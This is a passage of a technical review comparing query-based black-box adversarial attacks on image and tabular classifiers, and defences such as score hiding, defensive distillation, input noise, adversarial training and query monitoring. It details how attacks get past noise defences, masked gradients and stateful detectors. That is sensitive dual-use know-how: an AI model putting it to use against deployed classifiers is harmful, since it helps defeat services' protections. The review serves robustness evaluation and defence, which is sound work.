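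The subspace helped less on the Swin Transformer, where it improved ARS-OPT by a factor of 1.8. Image size may explain this. ARS-OPT's subspace has 9,408 dimensions for both models, which is a 28-fold reduction for Inception-v4's larger images and a 16-fold one for Swin's. If the subspace holds the same share of the gradient in both cases, the formula for probe accuracy predicts about 1.3 times as much improvement on Inception-v4, which is close to what happened. On Swin, the momentum in ARS-OPT made a bigger difference. Even without a subspace, ARS-OPT nearly matched QEBA in the untargeted attacks and beat it in the targeted ones.

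The ranking also depends on whether the attack is targeted. PARS-OPT with two surrogates did best in both untargeted columns, but ARS-OPT in a subspace did best in both targeted ones. This fits the earlier point that a surrogate may never reach the target class in the direction the attack is exploring. AHA, which uses the results of earlier queries to guide its steps, was second for targeted attacks on Inception-v4 and last for untargeted attacks on Swin. HopSkipJump was behind Sign-OPT in three columns but well ahead of it in targeted attacks on Swin.

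The ranking of attacks can also reverse with a different query budget. On Inception-v4, GeoDA's untargeted distortion was less than half of Sign-OPT's after 2,000 queries (20.12 against 48.23) but slightly higher after 10,000 (9.69 against 8.79).

QEBA's advantage over HopSkipJump can be measured in distortion or in queries. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, QEBA's distortion after 10,000 queries was 3.2 times smaller than HopSkipJump's. QEBA reached HopSkipJump's final distortion after between 2,000 and 4,000 queries, so it needed 2.5 to 5 times fewer queries. PARS-OPT with two surrogates was already below that distortion at 2,000 queries, with a distortion of 9.91.

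In every column, the best attack was one of Xu and colleagues' own, though its lead was sometimes narrow. For example, in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4 with the same two surrogates, Prior-OPT reached 3.12 and PARS-OPT reached 3.05.

### Why HopSkipJump looks weaker than it did in 2019

In Chen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, HopSkipJump's untargeted distortion was 2.30 after 5,000 queries and 0.84 after 20,000. Xu and colleagues measured 11.65 after 10,000 queries, which is at least five times what those results would suggest.

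One reason is that Chen and colleagues reported medians, while Xu and colleagues reported means. If nine images end with a distortion of 1 and a tenth ends with 60, the median is 1 and the mean is 6.9. A few images whose distortion stays high are enough to produce a gap of this size.

The networks also differed. Chen and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Sign-OPT's mean distortion was about twice as large against the Swin Transformer as against a ResNet-101.

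Image size probably contributed less. The same change to every pixel value gives an L2 distortion 1.33 times as large at 299 by 299 pixels as at 224 by 224. But the Swin Transformer took images of the same size as Chen and colleagues' network, and HopSkipJump's mean distortion on it was still 10.64. The earlier test also used only 100 images, which makes its median less certain but is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

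Different starting points may explain much of the rest. After 2,000 queries on Inception-v4, HopSkipJump's mean distortion was 44.5. In Chen and colleagues' test, even the slow Boundary Attack had a median distortion of 36.9 after 1,000 queries, so the later attacks probably started further from the originals. An untargeted attack that starts from random noise needs more noise to fool a network that is robust to it.

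The targeted results are consistent with this. Both teams started targeted attacks from real images of the target class, and their results are much closer. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median distortion was 10.95 in 2019, and its mean distortions in the later test were 12.75 on Swin and 19.52 on Inception-v4. The mean and median may also be closer in targeted attacks because most images still have a large distortion after that many queries. The published figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

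### What scores are worth

A fair test of how much scores help an attacker must run score-based and label-only attacks on the same models. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) does this for 29 query-based attacks, 16 of them score-based. It uses the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. Its query averages include only successful attacks, and it counts an untargeted label-only attack as a failure once it passes 10,000 queries.

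The following figures come from BlackboxBench's public leaderboard and are for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Judging by the attacks included, they are for untargeted attacks under an L-infinity limit.

| Attack | Feedback | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCG | scores and a surrogate | 100% | 38 | 1 |
| Square Attack | scores | 98.6% | 79 | 26 |
| Sign Flip | labels | 100% | 203 | 120 |
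| Moon and colleagues' block search | scores | 100% | 380 | 183 |
| RayS | labels | 100% | 512 | 339 |
| CISA | labels and a surrogate | 100% | 1,033 | 467 |
| QEBA | labels | 100% | 1,332 | 576 |
| Sign-OPT | labels | 96% | 1,803 | 1,560 |
| HopSkipJump | labels | 91% | 1,906 | 1,025 |

The Square Attack and RayS are useful to compare because both push pixel values up or down by the same amount and differ mainly in whether they use the model's scores. RayS needed 6.5 times as many queries. *Back in Black* lists ImageNet results in which RayS needed about eight times as many on a ResNet-50 (574 against 73) and four times as many on Inception v3 (748 against 197).

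That range is a reasonable estimate of how many more queries these two attacks need without scores, but it doesn't apply to label-only attacks in general. Sign Flip, which flips the signs of randomly chosen changes, needed only 2.6 times as many queries as the Square Attack and about half as many as the score-based block search, so a good search can make up for having less feedback.

In the BlackboxBench results that appear to be for L2 attacks on the same network, attacks that use scores do not always need fewer queries than attacks that use only labels. Triangle Attack, which uses only labels, succeeded every time with an average of 487 queries, while the Square Attack, which uses scores, succeeded 98.2% of the time with an average of 586. The Boundary Attack succeeded only 5% of the time, so its average of 2,103 queries covers just the easiest images. HopSkipJump averaged more queries,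 2,692, but succeeded 90% of the time.

A few entries on the leaderboard look like copying errors. GeoDA has the same mean, median and success rate against ResNet-50 in the L-infinity and L2 tables, though its results against most other networks differ between the two. In the targeted tables, an evolutionary attack and Sign-OPT have the same mean (12,381.3 queries), median (8,654) and success rate (22%). Large gaps between attacks are therefore more reliable than small ones.

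### Surrogates and the cost they hide

Zheng and colleagues rank CISA first among label-only attacks and MCG first among score-based ones. Both combine surrogate models with queries, which the researchers see as the most promising approach. MCG's median of one query means at least half of its successful attacks fooled the model on the first query. Almost all the work happened before that query, on surrogates the attacker already had, and the query count excludes the data and computing needed to train them.

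Results from a newer benchmark, *TransferBench* (2025), give less support for combining queries with surrogates. It covers attacks that build an adversarial example from several surrogates, including some attacks that then refine the example by querying the target. The tests include 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with varied pairs of surrogates and targets, including targets trained to resist attacks. The methods did not generalise to the harder settings, and refining the examples with queries brought little or no benefit. According to the paper, earlier tests were too favourable because they didn't examine how the choice of surrogates affects the results.

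This finding may not apply to CISA, which Zheng and colleagues classify as a gradient-estimation attack. But it is a reason to compare any surrogate-assisted attack with plain transfer from the same surrogates. Without that baseline, a low query count could just mean that the surrogates closely resemble the target.

### Other reasons the numbers differ

The search space can matter more than the search method, as the lists of substitute words did in the 2020 text benchmark. For images, the choice of norm has a similar effect. *Back in Black* reports that the Square Attack against Inception v3 had 99.7% success with 197 queries under an L-infinity limit of 0.05, and 92.2% with 1,100 queries under an L2 limit of 5. Changing every value of a 299-by-299 image by 0.05 gives an L2 distortion of about 26, so the L-infinity limit allows much larger changes.

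The choice of images matters less, provided there are enough of them. Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images and found that the attacks kept their relative order. Results for individual images varied widely, and some images, which tended to lie far from the decision boundary, were hard for every attack. A test with a few dozen images could therefore favour one attack by chance.

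The choice of network has a larger effect. In the same study, the newer ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 generally took more queries per success than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, so a new attack tested on a ResNet-50 can easily look better than an old one tested on a vision transformer. The dataset can also change which attack needs fewer queries. In the published results that *Back in Black* lists for an ImageNet ResNet-50, the Square Attack needed 73 queries and PPBA, another score-based attack, needed 481. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 in BlackboxBench, PPBA needed slightly fewer than the Square Attack (65 against 79).

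Tuning is harder to check because papers rarely tune every attack equally. For instance, only DACES had automatic tuning in Duwe and colleagues' comparison, and an older attack's original settings may suit a different budget. Query counts also don't measure running time, which differed threefold between DACES and CGBA for the same number of queries on a GPU.

Most published numbers come from researchers comparing their own method with older ones. They know their own attack best and have an incentive to tune it well, while an older attack may run with default settings or in someone else's code. This imbalance affects HopSkipJump more than most attacks because it is the usual baseline. Every HopSkipJump result in *Back in Black* comes from a paper that introduced a competing attack. Its ImageNet success rates there range from 19.9% to 84%, under different norms, limits and budgets.

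Researchers could avoid some of these problems by publishing the distortion of each image after every query. Readers could then calculate all three measures for any budget and limit, and see whether a high mean came from a general weakness or from a few difficult images.

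## What defences change

Every search for adversarial examples relies on information in the model's outputs. Beam search, for example, needs scores to rank its candidates, and binary search needs reliable labels. Most defences take away information the search needs but leave the decision boundary unchanged. Fewer defences move the boundary, which is harder and usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

### Hiding the scores

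The simplest defence is to return only the label. Of the 20 attacks that *Back in Black* surveys, seven need the model's scores and would stop working. Greedy and beam searches over words would also lose the scores they use to rank candidates, but uniform-cost search needs only labels.

Another seven attacks in the survey, including HopSkipJump, need only labels. For images, then, hiding scores mostly increases the number of queries an attack needs. Going by the comparison between RayS and the Square Attack, the increase is a factor of four to eight, though it is smaller for some label-only searches. Hiding scores also prevents honest users from seeing how sure the model is.

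### Masking the gradient

Defensive distillation, a defence from 2016, made models look robust when they weren't. It uses a temperature T in the formula that turns a network's raw scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

The defender trains one network at a high temperature, trains a second network of the same design on the first one's probabilities, and then runs the second network at a temperature of 1.

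Suppose T is 20 during training, and the second network gives a handwritten digit a raw score of 60 for "7" and 0 for "1". At that temperature, the probability of "7" is about 0.95. At T = 1, the probability is so close to 1 (within about 10⁻²⁶) that a computer normally rounds it to 1. The gradient of the loss then becomes zero, so a gradient-based attack can't use it. But dividing both scores by 20 doesn't change which is larger, so the label and the decision boundary are the same at either temperature.

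Brendel and colleagues recount that distillation at first seemed to cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. When researchers ran the same attacks on the raw scores, the rate returned to almost 100%. When Brendel and colleagues tested distilled networks themselves, the fast gradient sign method failed completely, but the Boundary Attack still worked. Its median L2 distortion rose from 1.68 to 1.81 on MNIST and from 0.13 to 0.20 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase is about 50%, so the retraining may have moved the boundary a little. Even so, a distortion of 0.20 changes a typical pixel value by less than one level out of 255.

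Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump against three defences on MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Defence | Distortion limit | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 0.3 in L-infinity | 1,000 | 86% |
| Defensive distillation | 0.3 in L-infinity | 50,000 | 99% |
| Defensive distillation | 3 in L2 | 2,000 | 91% |
| Region-based classification | 0.3 in L-infinity | 2,000 | 82% |
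| Region-based classification | 3 in L2 | 2,000 | 93% |
| Adversarial training | 0.3 in L-infinity | 50,000 | 11.0% |

Region-based classification labels a random sample of points around the input and returns the majority label. This makes the gradient random, but HopSkipJump eventually did about as well as a white-box attack designed for this defence. Under the L2 norm, the Boundary Attack eventually did about as well too, but it found nothing within 1,000 queries.

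Turning every pixel pure black or white before classification also removes the gradient. When Chen and colleagues tested this defence on a random forest, the threshold between black and white made a large difference, probably because it affects how many pixels a small distortion can flip. With the threshold at 0.1, an attacker can turn every black pixel of a 28-by-28 image white with an L2 distortion of about 2.8. With the threshold at 0.5, over 91% of pixels need a change of at least 0.4, so a distortion of 3 can flip at most 56 of them. The higher threshold lowered accuracy on unaltered digits from 96% to 94.5%. At that threshold, HopSkipJump still succeeded on 99% of images within an L2 distance of 3 after 25,000 queries.

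### Adding noise to the answers

A defender can also make the model's answers slightly random by adding a little noise to every input before the model classifies it, as Byun, Go and Kim (2021) do in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*. The noise has to be small enough to leave ordinary predictions unchanged but large enough to disturb the search (*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, 2021).

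Both are possible because an image has so many dimensions. Suppose the boundary is 0.13 from the original image, which was HopSkipJump's median untargeted distortion on CIFAR-10 after 20,000 queries. If the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of the 3,072 pixel values, the noise has a length of about 0.55, or about four times the distance to the boundary. But nearly all of it runs parallel to the boundary. The part pointing toward the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the original image almost never changes label.

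HopSkipJump's probes are far more sensitive to noise. Even early in an attack, a typical probe on CIFAR-10 moves only about 0.00003 across the boundary. The noise is over 300 times larger, so the labels of such probes are nearly random.

The attacker can repeat each query and take the majority label. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, an 18-step binary search becomes more reliable as follows:

| Queries per step | Wrong majority at one step | At least one error in 18 steps | Total queries |
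|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% | 18 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 12% | 54 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2% | 90 |

That takes few queries, but it assumes the same error rate everywhere. When the defence adds noise to the input, most errors happen near the boundary, which is where a binary search ends up. At a point where the model gives its usual label only 55% of the time, the attacker needs about 270 queries for a majority vote to be right 95% of the time. At 52.5%, the attacker needs about 1,080, because halving the gap from 50% quadruples the number of queries.

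Occasional wrong labels affect a gradient estimate less, because one wrong label in 100 changes it little. If a share p of the labels is wrong at random, the useful part of the estimate is multiplied by 1 − 2p, and the attack needs 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many probes for the same accuracy. It needs about 1.2 times as many when 5% of labels are wrong, about six times at 30% and 100 times at 45%.

Greedy and beam searches have a different problem, because they choose the best of many noisy scores. Suppose 200 word replacements have no effect, one lowers the score by 0.02, and the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The largest apparent drop among the 200 useless replacements will be about 0.027, so the search will often choose one of them over the good one. Averaging 16 answers for each candidate cuts the noise to a quarter, which makes the good replacement stand out but raises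 the number of queries in the round from 201 to 3,216.

The published results on noise as a defence seem to disagree. Byun and colleagues report that small noise neutralised most of the eight query-based attacks they tried, with almost no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that randomised defences from major conferences offered almost no extra robustness against PopSkipJump, their version of HopSkipJump for noisy labels. PopSkipJump needs far fewer queries than repeating every query and voting on the label would.

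Both findings are plausible. Small noise barely moves the boundary where a wrong label becomes more likely than the right one, but it increases the number of queries needed to find that boundary. An attack designed for noisy answers can make the extra queries, while one designed for exact answers may never find the boundary. Noise is therefore useful to a service that limits queries, but the failure of an unmodified HopSkipJump is weak evidence of a noisy model's robustness. New defences against score-based search continue to appear, such as *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026).

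### Moving the boundary

In adversarial training, the defender attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it to label the resulting examples correctly. If this works, the nearest misclassified input is further from the original, and extra queries can't bring it closer.

In Chen and colleagues' MNIST experiments, HopSkipJump succeeded on only 11.0% of images against the adversarially trained network after 50,000 queries, but on at least 82% against the other two defences within 2,000. The adversarially trained network still labelled 87.6% of the attacked images correctly.

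In a more recent ImageNet test, published at AAAI 2026, Xu and colleagues made untargeted L2 attacks on adversarially trained models and on models defended with MIMIR. They describe MIMIR as having the best results on RobustBench, a public robustness benchmark. An attack counted as successful if it brought the typical change per pixel value below about eight levels out of 255. The surrogate for PARS-OPT and Prior-OPT was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a sensible choice because a surrogate's resemblance to its target matters so much. Xu and colleagues report that their own attacks performed best against these defences.

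That result is about the attacks more than the defences. It suggests that momentum and surrogate gradients still help when the boundary is further away, so a tester who used only older label-only attacks could overestimate a defended model's robustness.

### Training on changes that can really happen

Adversarial training is harder to apply to discrete data because the usual gradient attacks produce feature values that no real input has. To measure the effect, Eykholt and colleagues trained one version of their classifier for malware-generated domain names on altered feature vectors and another on altered domain names found by beam search.

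| Training | Accuracy on ordinary names | Accuracy on adversarial names |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92% | 19% |
| With adversarial feature vectors | 82% | 29% |
| With adversarial domain names | 92% | 45% |

Training on feature vectors lowered ordinary accuracy by ten points and raised accuracy against real attacks by only ten. The model probably lost useful distinctions by learning to resist changes that no real name could produce. Training on real names raised accuracy against attacks by 26 points with no measured loss of ordinary accuracy, but the model still classified only 45% of adversarial names correctly. Even that figure may be too high, because the search used in training ranked changes with a learned model, which was weaker than brute force against the undefended classifier.

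Searching for real adversarial inputs can be too slow for training, so Kireev and colleagues replace their graph search with a gradient attack on a relaxed version of the problem. The relaxed attack can make fractional changes at a proportional price. If a payment card of another type costs $20, for example, the attack can move halfway to that type for $10. The relaxed cost is never higher than the real one, so the attack can still make every change a real attacker could afford, along with many that are impossible.

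This is open to the same objection as training on feature vectors, but here the prices limit how far the impossible inputs can stray. Kireev and colleagues also checked whether the training was worth doing at all, by comparing it with a model that ignores every feature the attacker can change. Such a model is immune to the attacks they consider. These are the accuracies without adversarial training:

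| Dataset | All features | Without changeable features | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Card transactions (IEEE-CIS) | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

For Twitter bots, the defender can drop the features an attacker can change and lose almost nothing. The attacker's edges remain in the transformation graph, but all of them become useless.

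On the other two datasets, training against an attacker with a fixed budget worked as long as the defender didn't underestimate that budget. Overestimating it also did harm. On card transactions, training against a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that dropping the three features the attacker could change worked better. An attacker with $30 can change all three, so a model trained against that budget has to withstand every possible change to them and can learn little from them.

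Real attackers may care about profit instead of a fixed budget. Kireev and colleagues therefore also trained models with a separate attack budget for each example, equal to what the attacker would gain from it minus a minimum profit. This protects the most valuable targets most. On home loans, fixed-budget training did little against profit-seeking attackers, and one setting increased their profit. Training with the profit-based budgets improved robustness against both kinds of attacker. Even when it guarded only against attackers seeking a profit of $1 million or more, it cut the attack success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy. The profit-based version is therefore the better choice for a defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim.

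### Limiting and monitoring queries

A rate limit slows attacks without changing the model. With a limit of 500 queries a day, a 20,000-query attack takes 40 days.

A service can also record past queries and flag new ones that closely resemble them. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues found that recent detectors didn't provide the complete protection claimed for them, but that adding randomness to the inputs made them more robust. Such detectors may also wrongly flag an ordinary user who uploads several photographs of the same scene.

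Chen and colleagues suggest adding an "unknown" label for inputs on which the model has low confidence. "Unknown" answers would then cover the old boundary between "tiger cat" and "bus". A new boundary would separate "unknown" from "bus", but it should be further from the original image. However, the model would also return "unknown" for some legitimate queries.

### Why a failed attack proves little

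An attack can fail because the model is robust, or because the attack ran out of queries, got stuck at a local optimum or relied on information that the defence hides. Brendel and colleagues blame this ambiguity for premature claims that networks were robust. Distillation is a clear example, since the 0.5% success rate was due to weaknesses in the attacks rather than the robustness of the network.

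Evaluators can catch some of these mistakes by running label-only attacks alongside white-box ones. A white-box attacker can see everything a label-only attacker can, so a well-designed white-box attack should do at least as well. If it does worse, it is probably flawed, or the defence is masking the gradient. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, HopSkipJump's 11.0% beat the 7.4% of BIM, a white-box attack that takes repeated small gradient steps. Testing with BIM alone would have overestimated the network's robustness. Chen and colleagues recommend HopSkipJump as a first test of new defences, partly because it needs no access to the model's details.

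The evaluator should then combine the results image by image. Suppose a model labels 100 images correctly, a white-box attack fools it on 40, and a label-only attack fools it on 30, including 10 that the white-box attack missed. Together the attacks fool the model on 50 images, so it is robust on at most 50, compared with 60 if only the white-box attack is counted. Further attacks can only lower this figure or leave it unchanged.

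A failed search rules out an adversarial example only if it covered every allowed change, as uniform-cost search did for the purchases in the Twitter-bot experiment. No number of queries can cover the whole region around an original image, so ruling one out there would require a mathematical proof about that region.
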